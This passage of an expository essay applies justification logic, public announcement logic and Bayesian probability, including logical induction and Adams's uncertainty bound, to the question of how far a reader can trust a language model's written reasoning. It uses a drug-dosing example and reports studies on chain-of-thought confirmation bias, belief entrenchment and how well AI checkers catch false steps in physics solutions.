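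3. (b·x):(T → D)
4. ((b·x)·((a·x)·y)):D

The last term shows what the answer depends on. It uses the rule twice, and the weight and each piece of arithmetic once. A model that writes only "350 mg" gives the reader D but no term for it.

Some systems add an operation "!": if t justifies F, then !t justifies the claim that t justifies F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples of !t, a referee's report on a proof and the output of a program that has checked one. A model's statement that it has double-checked its calculation looks like !t, but it is one only if some checking took place.

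A constant specification can include e₁:A, then e₂:(e₁:A), and so on without end, but no level depends on the ones above it. The agent gets from premises to conclusion by application, which is not a further premise, so the series does not create the regress in Lewis Carroll's story of the Tortoise.

### Matching the readings to the axioms

Nothing so far requires justifications to lead to the truth. Systems that do require it add a *factivity* axiom:

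t:F → F

This expresses the guarantee reading, on which the answer is true if it has a justification of the required kind. The endorsed-pattern reading corresponds to application and the constant specification. The constant specification contains the steps that the model accepts without further argument, and application carries them over to later premises. This pairing is an interpretation and not part of the logic, which Artemov designed for mathematical proofs. A proof of F always makes F true, so there was little reason to distinguish the two readings.

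A formal system can have constants and application without factivity, which fits a model that keeps to its patterns and is sometimes wrong. It can also have factivity with an empty constant specification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the agent with an empty specification "absolutely skeptical" because no axiom counts as justified for it, though it can still draw conclusions from justifications that others supply.

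*Analytic Tableaux for Justification Logics* (Ghari 2016) uses models in which each term t has a set of formulas for which it is admissible evidence. The condition for application is that if A → B is in the set for s and A is in the set for t, then B must be in the set for s·t. This condition doesn't mention truth. Factivity requires a separate condition, that every formula in any of these sets is true. Logicians therefore get factivity by excluding every model in which evidence is misleading, rather than deriving it from the form of the reasoning.

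The unmentioned maximum of 1,000 mg a day shows how the pairing helps a reader locate an error. D must be true if R, W and the two conditionals are. The maximum makes D false, so factivity must fail for at least one part of the term. Which part depends, as before, on what the rule means. If the rule covers every patient, factivity fails for x, the reason for believing the rule. If it is only the usual rule, factivity fails for a, and the model has endorsed a bad pattern. The guarantee reading covers the answer *given its premises*, so it requires only that a and b be factive and leaves x and y to the user.

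An example from Bertrand Russell is more difficult. A man believes that the late Prime Minister's name began with a B because he thinks it was Balfour. It was actually Campbell-Bannerman, which Russell also counts as beginning with a B. Let w be the man's wrong reason and B his true belief. Then w:B → B is also true, because an "if … then" formula is true whenever its second half is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *induced factivity*.

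A language model can also reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Suppose it writes that 70 × 15 = 1,150 and that 1,150 ÷ 3 = 350. The two mistakes cancel out, so factivity holds for this answer even though the reasoning is worthless. The remedy in Russell's case is to remove the right reason from the assumptions and check whether w:B → B still follows. It doesn't, because there is a logical model in which w is evidence for B and B is false. A single true instance of t:F → F is therefore not enough for the guarantee reading, which needs factivity for the parts of the term, established without assuming the answer. A user who compares the model's answer with an answer key learns that 350 mg is right, but not whether the steps support it.

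Sums raise a related problem for long traces, which often contain several attempts to answer a question. If s is a good derivation and t is a bad one that supports a falsehood, then s + t supports that falsehood too. The trace as a whole is not factive even though it contains a sound argument, so the reader has to pick out the part that supports the answer.

The endorsed-pattern half of the pairing also has a gap. The constant a justifies a conditional about a patient of 70 kg. In propositional logic, the claim that a patient weighs 84 kg is a separate letter with no connection to W, so whether a also justifies the conditional for 84 kg depends on what whoever writes the constant specification puts in it. The specification can range from containing only what a single derivation needs to letting every constant justify every axiom. Logics with quantifiers can turn a justification for an arbitrary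 weight into one for all weights, but someone still has to decide that the model's reasoning was about an arbitrary weight, because one worked answer doesn't show that it was.

The application axiom also holds without exception for terms of any length, which makes it stricter than any real model's reasoning. It therefore describes commitments, in Brandom's sense, better than behaviour: anyone who accepts x:R, y:W and the two constants *ought* to accept 350 mg.

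The pairing cannot express the claim that the model gave its answer because of the reasons it wrote. In a well-known example, a driver passes through an area full of fake barns, none of them red, and sees a real red barn. His belief that it is a barn isn't knowledge if it rests only on how barns look, since a fake would have fooled him. But he does know that it is a red barn, which implies that it is a barn. Hintikka's K has a single formula for both cases, so closure seems to fail. Justification logic has two formulas, u:B for the belief based on looks and (c·v):B for the belief based on seeing a red barn, where c justifies "if it is a red barn, it is a barn". This lets us treat only the second as knowledge while preserving closure.

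Still, the driver has both justifications, and the formulas don't show which one he relied on. An algorithm can take any theorem of the basic modal logic and fill in suitable justification terms. A good justification can therefore be added after the conclusion is reached, as in post-hoc reasoning, and still be formally as good as one that came first.

### What a reader learns from a step

Public announcement logic adds communication to possible worlds. The formula [φ!]ψ means that if someone truthfully announces φ to everybody, ψ is true afterwards. A truthful announcement removes every world in which φ is false. The logic can serve as a simple account of someone reading a language model's answer, with each line treated as an announcement.

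Suppose another nurse knows the usual dosing rule and that a maximum, if there is one, would be 1,000 mg a day. She doesn't know whether the drug has this maximum or whether the patient weighs 70 kg or 84 kg. That leaves four worlds, with these doses:

| | No daily maximum | Maximum of 1,000 mg a day |
|---|---|---|
| Patient weighs 70 kg | 350 mg | about 333 mg |
| Patient weighs 84 kg | 420 mg | about 333 mg |

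A model with access to the chart writes that the patient weighs 70 kg, which removes the bottom row. It then writes that the patient needs 1,050 mg a day, which removes the world with the maximum and leaves only 350 mg. If the drug has no maximum, both announcements were true and the nurse knows the dose. She has also learned that there is no maximum, although the model never mentioned one.

If the drug does have a maximum, the line about 1,050 mg is false, and the update fails. In the semantics that Arthaud and Rinard set out, [φ!]ψ is true whenever φ is false, whatever ψ is. So it is true that after this announcement the nurse knows the dose is 350 mg, and also true that she knows it isn't. The formula therefore doesn't describe what a reader learns from a false step. If the nurse removes the worlds anyway, she removes the actual one and becomes certain of the wrong dose. Later true lines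 can't restore the actual world, because announcements only remove worlds.

The line "70 × 15 = 1,050", by contrast, is true in all four worlds and removes none. So for a reader who is perfect at logic and arithmetic, a line is informative only if it says more than what follows from the earlier lines, and then it contains a factual claim that needs support from elsewhere. One way to read a trace is therefore to check whether each line would be true in every case that the earlier lines leave open. "The patient needs 1,050 mg a day" fails this test, although it looks like arithmetic, because it rules out a maximum dose. Most participants in the study by Park and colleagues missed omissions of this sort. Real readers do learn from pure arithmetic, and impossible worlds could represent what they learn.

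Arthaud and Rinard also consider listeners who are too shallow to follow an announcement. They give each world a copy in which the announcement never happened, and these listeners can't tell the two apart. If they know their own depth, the announcement doesn't change what they know about plain facts. It would be sensible for anyone who doesn't understand a step to respond this way. But depth here counts only layers of knowledge, and a claim about a dose has none, so no listener is too shallow to follow it.

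The one announcement the nurse can always treat as true is that the model *wrote* "1,050 mg a day". Which worlds this removes depends on the model. If the model would have written the same line for a drug with a maximum, the announcement removes neither world in the top row. If the model would only have been less likely to write it for such a drug, the nurse needs probabilities. These have their own version of logical omniscience, known as the problem of logical uncertainty.

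### What the logics take for granted about a model

Each of these logics starts from an agent in a definite state, such as a set of compatible worlds, a belief base or a constant specification. A textbook author describes this state at the start. Nobody has such a description of a language model. Because its sampling is random, the model may accept a step in one conversation and reject it in the next, so it is doubtful that any single description would fit.

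Probabilistic justification logic can loosen this assumption. In *The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics*, Kokkinis (2019) reads t:α as "the agent believes α for reason t" and allows false reasons. In his example, an agent gets the same news from a reliable newspaper and an unreliable neighbour, and gives the newspaper a probability of at least 0.8 as a justification and the neighbour at least 0.2. A user could write that a model follows the step a with a probability of at least 0.98, but that number would have to come from the model's record.

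The logics also start from formulas, while a model writes sentences, so someone has to decide what the sentences mean before applying the logic. "15 mg per kilogram per day" can mean a rule with or without exceptions, and the choice between these readings decided whether the fault lay in x or in a.

The constant specification is the hardest part to fill in for a model. Including a in it assumes that the model accepts the step from weight to daily total, but a user who relies on the endorsed pattern wants to find out whether it does. Evidence can come from the model's verdicts on inferences, including those about what must or might be the case, and from whether its answers change as they should when the premises change. Given x, y, a and b, application yields a term for 350 mg even if the rule is out of date or someone has misread the chart. The nurse has to read the drug's label to find out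 whether R is true, and ask the model about other patients to find out whether a belongs in its constant specification.

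## Putting a probability on the conclusion

A nurse who reads "1,050 mg a day" in a model's answer learns for certain only that the model wrote it. How much this should affect her confidence in the dose depends on how often the model writes such lines when they are true and how often it writes them when they are false. Probability theory turns these two frequencies into a degree of confidence in the answer. But in standard probability theory, nobody can become more confident of something by working it out, which makes the theory difficult to apply to reasoning.

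### Credence and Bayes's rule

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.80 that an answer is right should think 80 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it is. A *conditional* credence, P(H | E), is the credence in H on the supposition that E is true. It equals P(H and E) divided by P(E), and Bayes's rule follows from this definition:

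P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, such as "this answer is right", and E is a piece of evidence. P(H) is the *prior*, the credence in H before learning E. A Bayesian who learns E and nothing else takes P(H | E) as the new credence in H.

Suppose a model gets 80% of dosing questions right, and a pharmacist checks its answers by skimming the steps. This check passes 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 80 are right and 72 of those pass, while 20 are wrong and 10 of those pass. So the probability that an answer is right is 72/82, or about 0.88, if it passes, and 8/18, or about 0.44, if it fails.

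The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds are 4 to 1, and a pass multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which gives 7.2 to 1. The likelihood ratio measures how informative the check is. If 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers pass, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds, however thorough the check looks. A model's remark that it has double-checked its work is very weak evidence that the answer is right if the model adds it to nearly every answer.

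A second check with the same pass rates would raise the odds to about 13 to 1, a probability of 0.93, but only if its errors are independent of the first's. Someone who reads the same steps twice will probably overlook the same missing maximum both times. The probability also depends on the prior. If the model gets only 20% of questions of a given type right, an answer that passes the pharmacist's check has only about a 0.31 probability of being right.

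The likelihood ratio can be low for untrained readers. In the study by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, people who saw the model's trace accepted 76% of the right answers and about 55% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.4. Half of the answers were right, so an accepted answer had about a 0.58 probability of being right.

### Why reasoning cannot move an ideal Bayesian

If the user has supplied the dosing rule and the patient's weight, then whether 350 mg follows is a question of arithmetic, and standard probability theory doesn't allow a prior of 0.80 for a piece of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), a probability function has to give every logical truth a probability of 1, which again assumes logical omniscience.

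*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, since an "if … then" statement is true whenever its second half is true. A claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it. So if the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian is at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

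Conditioning on a claim T that already has a credence of 1 doesn't change the probability of a conclusion H, because P(H and T)/P(T) is then just P(H). An ideal Bayesian already gives every mathematical truth a credence of 1, so it could learn from a model's text that a patient weighs 70 kg, but would learn nothing from the line "70 × 15 = 1,050" or from any mathematical proof.

The usual defence of this demand is based on betting. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls credences *coherent* if no series of bets made in accordance with them would lose in every possible state of the world. Someone with a credence of 0.90 that 70 × 15 = 1,050 will sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the equation is true. The equation is true in every possible state, so the seller always loses 10 cents.

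The statistician L. J. Savage noted that this demand would require anyone who has to bet on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking quoted this remark in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) and suggested that people need a credence of 1 in a logical truth only when they know it is a logical truth. This permits a prior of 0.80 for the drug dose but gives little help in choosing the number because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, proposals of this kind leave open what probability a claim should have before anyone has proved it.

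Garber came to the problem from the history of science. In 1915 Einstein supported general relativity with an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians can't explain this, because known evidence has a credence of 1 and conditioning on it changes nothing. Garber replied that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that his theory *entailed* the anomaly. A logically omniscient Einstein would have seen this at once, but real people have to work such things out. In Garber's view, not knowing the smallest prime above one million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has.

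Garber considers two ways for a Bayesian to learn that p entails q. One is to raise P(q | p) to 1 and then make all other credences as coherent as possible. But there are many ways to do that, and one can raise the credence in a theory while another lowers it. The other is to condition on "p entails q" as evidence. Garber allows for this by treating the statement as a single unit and ignoring its inner structure, so that it can have a credence below 1.

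His approach suits someone reading a model's stated reasoning. Say the nurse has a credence of 0.95 that the premises are true and an independent credence of 0.80 that they entail a dose of 350 mg. Her credence in that dose should then be at least 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. If she works through the steps and becomes certain that they are valid, her credence in the dose should be at least 0.95. The remaining doubt is about the chart and the drug's label, and more reasoning from the same premises won't remove it.

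### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly answer the question of what credence a claim should have before anyone has proved it. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market that opens every day, forever. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 80 cents is a credence of 0.80. Each day, a slow process of deduction publishes more theorems. The traders are computer programs that see the prices and place orders. Their computing time can grow only polynomially with the number of the day (as its square or cube, for example), the usual standard for efficient computation.

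A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem is proved on day t, every share is worth $1, so the trader makes a sure 50 cents a day from then on, having never risked more than t times 50 cents. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. This is a weaker requirement than coherence, which rules out sure losses even to a bookmaker who knows all of logic.

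Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this criterion. Each day, the program combines the strategies of a growing list of traders into one and searches for prices at which that strategy would earn almost nothing. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices.

Every price converges to a limit, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, theorems are priced at $1 and contradictions at $0, and the prices together obey the laws of probability.

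The prices can also become accurate before the proofs are found. If a program can efficiently list a series of theorems, the inductor eventually gives the nth theorem a price close to $1 by day n, even if its proof won't be found until much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. If there is no efficient way to predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

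Someone who trusts a language model's next proof because its earlier ones held up is in a similar position to Hardy. But two further theorems show that these guarantees don't extend to a single answer on a single day. First, someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because one bad day can't produce unlimited profits. Second, no computable function gives, for every theorem and margin of error, a day from which the price stays within that margin of $1. Such a function would let a computer decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which is impossible for theories that can describe computer programs. So if a logical inductor prices a sentence at 99 cents today, nobody can infer from the criterion how far off that price might be.

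A language model doesn't meet the logical induction criterion just by stating probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that does meet it, but they call it impractical. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that the way the algorithm updates its probabilities is not very transparent. So even a logical inductor would give a reader probabilities that are good in the long run, but no reasons the reader could check.

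### How errors add up along a chain

Readers of a long trace can also start from the reliability of its steps. If a chain has twenty steps, and each has a 98% chance of being correct given that all the earlier ones are, the probability that all twenty are correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. The steps don't have to be independent for this to hold.

If 98% is only the overall rate of correct steps, the share of flawless chains depends on how the errors cluster. A 20-step chain has 0.4 errors on average. If no chain has more than one error, 60% of chains are flawless. If the errors all fall in the same few chains, making every step in them wrong, 98% are flawless.

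The logician Ernest Adams studied how doubt passes from the premises of an argument to its conclusion. He defined the *uncertainty* U of a claim as 1 minus its probability. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion C is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

U(C) ≤ U(P₁) + U(P₂) + … + U(Pₙ)

If a valid argument has twenty premises, each with a probability of 98%, their uncertainties sum to 20 × 0.02 = 0.40, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.60. With fifty such premises, the sum reaches 1 and the lower bound falls to 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the bound can't be improved in general. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some probability function makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum.

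But long traces usually contain premises that the argument doesn't need, so a refined version of the bound gives each premise a weight. A premise has a weight of 0 if the conclusion doesn't depend on it, and ½ if it belongs to a pair in which either premise would do. Suppose four of the twenty premises belong to an abandoned attempt and six form three such pairs. The other ten have a weight of 1, so the uncertainty is at most (10 + 6 × ½) × 0.02 = 0.26, and the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.74. Dead ends therefore don't lower the bound if the reader can tell which premises the conclusion depends on.

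These figures are all minimums, because a conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. A later line in the trace may correct an early error, an error may not affect the answer, or two errors may cancel out. If 67% of chains are flawless and half of the flawed ones still end in the right answer, the model is right about 83% of the time.

An answer can therefore be considerably more reliable than the chain that leads to it. The extra reliability comes from the model's record rather than from the argument. If a reader finds a mistake in this example, the probability that the answer is right drops from 0.83 to 0.50, unless the reader can see that the mistake was repaired or made no difference. People or programs have to grade real chains to obtain both the 98% and the 50%.

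### The model's own probabilities

A trace is only one of many that the model could have written. If Q is the question, R a trace and A an answer, the probability that the model gives A is a sum over all possible traces:

P(A | Q) = Σ P(A | Q, R) × P(R | Q)

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes chain-of-thought methods as averaging over all possible traces, with each trace weighted by its probability. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this average from the probability that the same model gives the answer without first writing a trace.

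In an invented example, a question about a 70 kg patient leads a model to write three kinds of trace:

| Kind of trace | Probability of the trace | Probability of "350 mg" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the weight rule | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |
| Recalls a daily maximum | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Confuses the units | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |

The model answers 350 mg only about 72% of the time, though someone who sees a trace of the first kind might think it is almost certain to. Real models can write far too many traces for anyone to compute the sum. People can estimate which answer has the largest total by sampling many traces and taking the most common answer, a method called *self-consistency*.

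The sum measures how strongly the model favours an answer, not the probability that the answer is right. If the drug's maximum is actually 1,000 mg a day, the model gives a wrong answer 72% of the time, and more samples will only make it look more settled on that answer.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that the answer a model favours before it starts writing affects both factors in the sum. They gave multiple-choice questions to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured each model's prior belief by the probabilities it gave the options without a trace, then compared these with the traces it wrote.

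Wan and colleagues' main case is Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model started with a strong preference, it wrote shorter traces that said more in favour of one answer and gave fewer reasons against the others. These traces were also more likely to support the answer it initially preferred. For the second factor, Wan and colleagues had four stronger models decide which answer each trace supported. Mistral-7B sometimes chose a different answer from the one they identified, especially when its initial preference was weak.

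Keeping a strong initial preference isn't necessarily a bias, since well-founded confidence should be hard to change. The one-sided arguments are a bigger problem for the reader. If the model would have argued just as well for 350 mg even if that dose were wrong, the argument has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader who starts at 0.80 because the model is usually right, then goes higher because the trace is persuasive, counts the model's answer twice.

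Writing a trace helped most with algebra problems, where Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 29.1% to 48.0%. On common-sense questions, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.0%. Wan and colleagues suggest that prior beliefs have more influence on questions that depend on background knowledge. Their evidence is correlational and comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, so it shows one way traces can go wrong but not how often this happens in current systems.

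### Whether credence moves in a known direction

There is a test for this kind of bias that works even when nobody knows the right answers. Before the pharmacist checks an answer, her credence in it is 0.80. She knows that it will rise to about 0.88 if the answer passes, which has a probability of 0.82, and fall to about 0.44 if it fails, which has a probability of 0.18. On average her new credence will be

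0.82 × (0.72/0.82) + 0.18 × (0.08/0.18) = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80

The expected credence equals the original one. The two probabilities cancel whatever the numbers are, so coherent reasoners can never expect their credence to move in a known direction. A quantity with this property is called a *martingale*. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them that Miss Scarlet was the murderer already believes it today. Logical inductors come to have approximately the same property when their credences change through thinking alone. Likewise, readers who can tell beforehand that an explanation will make them more confident should either be more confident already or discount its effect.

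He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models forecast events, discussed opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. A judge model read the reasoning and scored how strongly it favoured a claim at each step, from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fitted a straight line:

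change in belief = M × prior belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be about zero if a model's updates can't be predicted from its prior. If M is 0.10, a belief at 0.9 moves up 0.08 more per step than a belief at 0.1.

The score was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model wrote a chain of thought. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. Instructions to think critically made almost no difference overall (0.072, compared with 0.075 without instructions). He and colleagues also had two copies of a model debate each other. None of the 18 scores from the debates about forecasts differed significantly from zero.

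He et al. conclude that the models entrench the beliefs they start with, but a positive score can also arise without entrenchment. The martingale property concerns what reasoners expect, while the score averages over real questions. A coherent but underconfident reasoner might give a credence of 0.7 to claims that are true 90% of the time, and 0.3 to claims that are true 10% of the time. Good evidence would mostly raise its credence in the first group and lower it in the second, so the score would be positive even though every update is sensible. A model that starts cautiously and ends with a firm verdict would produce the same pattern.

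The accuracy of the forecasts counts against this explanation. Set-ups with scores further from zero made worse predictions, but an underconfident model that corrected itself should make better ones. At a score of about 0.04, the predictions were worse than giving every event a probability of 50%. He and colleagues didn't find this relationship for paper decisions, and opinions have no right answers to compare with, so entrenchment is less certain in both cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well score differently.

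### An endorsed pattern as a conditional credence

Conditional credences also offer a way to write down the endorsed-pattern reading. The daily rule of 15 mg per kilogram in three doses comes to 5 mg per kilogram per dose. A model that endorses the rule should therefore have

P(each dose is 5*w* mg | the rule applies and the patient weighs *w* kg) ≈ 1

for every weight *w*. This gives 350 mg for 70 kg and 420 mg for 84 kg, and it makes explicit that endorsing a pattern involves many cases.

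Conditional credences can also represent good patterns of inference that aren't valid. For example, a model might infer that a lamp arrived broken from the fact that the shop paid the return postage. Suppose 5% of items arrive broken, and the shop pays the return postage on all of these and on 1% of the rest. Then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0095), or about 84%, of the items whose return postage the shop paid arrived broken. The model is reasoning well if it draws its conclusion with a credence of 0.84, but not if it draws it with certainty. The inference is invalid either way, so logic alone can't distinguish the two cases.

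Still, a high conditional credence is not enough for endorsement. Someone who is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 also has a credence of 1 in it given that it rained last night, but they would not infer the sum from the rain. For uncertain claims, comparing P(H | E) with P(H) shows whether E raises the credence in H. This comparison fails in mathematics for an ideal Bayesian, whose credence in every mathematical claim is already 0 or 1.

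A conditional credence also doesn't show how the model would respond if it learned the premise. Garber regards conditioning as only one rational way to change one's mind, so a reasoner could have a high P(H | E), learn E, and reasonably adopt a different credence in H. Nor does a conditional credence show whether the reasoner accepts the inference rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a logician who rejects modus ponens but keeps following it. She would reach the same conclusions as other people, with the same confidence, so someone would have to ask her about the rule to find out that she rejects it.

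## Checking the steps by reading them

The pharmacist who passed 90% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones was made up, but researchers have measured how well language models and people catch mistakes by reading a model's steps. The results depend heavily on who is checking, what counts as a mistake, and whether the checker already knows the answer.

### Finding the first false step

The usual procedure is to number the steps, find the first false one, and judge whether the conclusion depends on it. Suppose a model works out the dose for an 84 kg patient, who should get 15 mg per kilogram per day in three equal doses:

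1. The patient needs 84 × 15 = 1,260 mg a day.
2. Split into two doses, that would be 680 mg each.
3. But the rule calls for three doses, so each dose is 1,260 ÷ 3 = 420 mg.
4. That is more than a 70 kg patient gets, which is 340 mg.

The first false step is step 2, because half of 1,260 is 630. Step 3 doesn't use it, so the reader can cross it out and 420 mg still follows. A harmless first mistake doesn't show whether the later steps are true, so the reader has to check them too. Step 4 is also false (a 70 kg patient gets 350 mg), but nothing else in the reasoning depends on it.

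Crossing out a false step doesn't work when the conclusion uses it. If step 1 had said 1,261 mg, and the model had rounded the final dose to the nearest milligram, the argument would be incomplete without that step. The reader would have to correct the step and redo what comes after it, which gives 420 mg again. The answer would then rest on an argument that the reader has repaired, which is good enough for the guarantee reading. On the endorsed-pattern reading, the slip still counts against the model, because next time it may make one that changes the dose.

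### Errors in 237 physics solutions

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tried this on a large scale. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with an answer key. They told the models to number their steps and carry out one logical operation in each. These solutions were therefore written for a reader and need not match whatever hidden reasoning came before them.

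For each solution, labellers separately judged whether the final answer was right and identified the earliest numbered step containing a false statement about the problem, about physics or mathematics, or about the solution's own earlier steps. A false statement counted even if the model later corrected it or never used it. Trying an approach and dropping it was allowed, but a false claim made along the way was an error. Missing derivations and plausible but unsupported claims did not count as errors.

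Because of this last rule, a solution counts as "clean" if it contains no false statements, even if its argument isn't valid. A solution that skipped the hard part of a derivation and just stated the correct result would be labeled clean.

Labels from people and labels from AI models that debated each other agreed on whether the final answer was right in 95.6% of cases. Locating the error was much harder. The people, the AI models and the final label all named the same first false step in only 19 of the 107 solutions that had an error. Two neighbouring steps were often both defensible choices. In a pilot, the labellers disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries something out before committing to it.

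Of the 237 solutions, 130 had the right answer and no false steps, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but at least one false step. An error therefore makes a wrong answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one, since 22% of the flawed solutions (24 of 107) still reached the right answer. Of the solutions with the right answer, 16% (24 of 154) contained a false step.

Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 by what the error did to the argument. They also had eight language models look for errors in all the solutions without seeing the answer key, and the last column gives the average share of these errors that the models flagged:

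| Kind of error | Solutions | Flagged without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired later, or made in an abandoned attempt | 8 | 45% |
| In a side remark that the question didn't ask for | 7 | 45% |
| In a calculation, but with no effect on the result | 7 | 57% |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 | 88% |

In one repaired case, the model stated that a quantity was 1, calculated several steps later that it was *d*, and finished with the correct formula. In one of the side remarks, the model misdescribed the phase of a wave passing through a slab of material, but the question asked for the wave's amplitude, which the model got right. In one of the calculations, the model used the wrong value for a factor that could only be 1 or −1. The factor entered two parts of the problem, and the errors cancelled out.

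In the remaining two solutions, the model was lucky. One question asked what changes in a model of a violin when the player puts a mute on the bridge, and whether the last affected quantity goes up or down. That quantity was a resonance frequency, but the language model argued that an amplitude goes down, and answered "down". The answer was right because the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency. The other question asked how many eigenvalues (characteristic numbers of a physical system) lie below 14. The language model argued that the nonzero eigenvalues come in identical pairs, and it counted zero and one pair. The two values in that pair actually differ, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count of three was correct.

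The eigenvalue case shows the difference between the two readings. The answer to the original question is right, but the argument from identical pairs can only give an odd number. If the question had asked how many eigenvalues lie below 11.8, the right answer would have been two, and anyone who reused the argument would have got it wrong.

Rejecting every solution with a false step would discard 22 right answers whose support was basically intact to avoid two lucky ones. That seems too strict, but the numbers are small, and Yeadon and colleagues present the two cases as illustrations, not as an estimate of how often lucky answers occur. Luck should also be more common on yes-or-no questions than on questions with a formula for an answer. The people and models who labeled the solutions could see the answer key, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors in solutions that ended correctly.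 The researchers themselves had to settle where the error was in 16 of the 24 solutions.

### How much a pass is worth

The eight checkers' results are realistic numbers to put into Bayes's rule. A checker's *sensitivity* is the share of flawed solutions it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean ones it passes. Without the answer key, the checkers' average sensitivity was 0.619 and their average specificity was 0.655. The mean of the two, called balanced accuracy, was 0.637, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

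Of the 237 solutions, 130 (55%) are clean. An average checker passes about 85 of the clean ones (0.655 × 130) and about 41 of the 107 flawed ones (0.381 × 107). So about 85 of the 126 solutions that pass are clean, and a pass raises the probability that a solution is clean from 55% to about 68%. The likelihood ratio is 1.7, close to the 1.8 assumed for the pharmacist. The probability that the *answer* is right rises from 65% to roughly 77%. The check is worth doing if it takes no effort, but an answer whose solution passes still has roughly a 23% chance of being wrong.

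The checkers varied widely around this average. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and passed 96% of the clean ones. A pass from Fable 5 raises the probability that a solution is clean to about 81%, and a flag means that there is an error about 94% of the time. (Fable 5 had also helped to settle about three of the disputed labels, too few to matter much.) DeepSeek's V4 Flash flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but also 92% of the clean ones, so its flags are almost no evidence of an error. The share of errors a checker catches is therefore hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate.

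A checker could correctly flag a solution as flawed for the wrong reason. On average, the checkers flagged a flawed solution and named its first false step only 26% of the time. Some of this is due to the labels, but on the 19 solutions where all the labels agreed, the figure was still only 38%.

In another condition, the checkers saw the solution one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, and judged each step as it appeared. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, to 0.614. False alarms accumulate when each step is judged separately. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, will flag at least one step in 40% of ten-step solutions that contain no error.

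### Checkers that know the answer

Tests of AI checkers often supply the answer key, which makes the checkers look much better. When Yeadon and colleagues gave their eight checkers the right answer, balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Nearly all the extra errors they caught were in solutions with a wrong answer, where the share they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the share flagged fell by 8 points, though with so few solutions the true effect could be between a fall of 20 points and a rise of 3.

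A program that only compared each final answer with the key, without reading any steps, would do better still. It would flag all 83 wrong answers and nothing else, missing the 24 flawed solutions with correct final answers. Its sensitivity would be 83/107 and its specificity 1, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888.

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether the checkers relied on the conclusion in the same way by keeping the solutions fixed and changing the answer presented to the checkers as correct. The experiment used seven of the checkers and had two parts.

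In one part, they took 82 solutions with wrong answers and gave the checkers a false answer key that listed each solution's own wrong answer as correct. The share of these solutions that the checkers flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key, so the false key made them overlook errors they could find unaided. In 177 cases, a checker without a key had identified the first false step exactly. The checkers passed the solution in 2 of these cases when they had the true key and in 98 when they had the false one.

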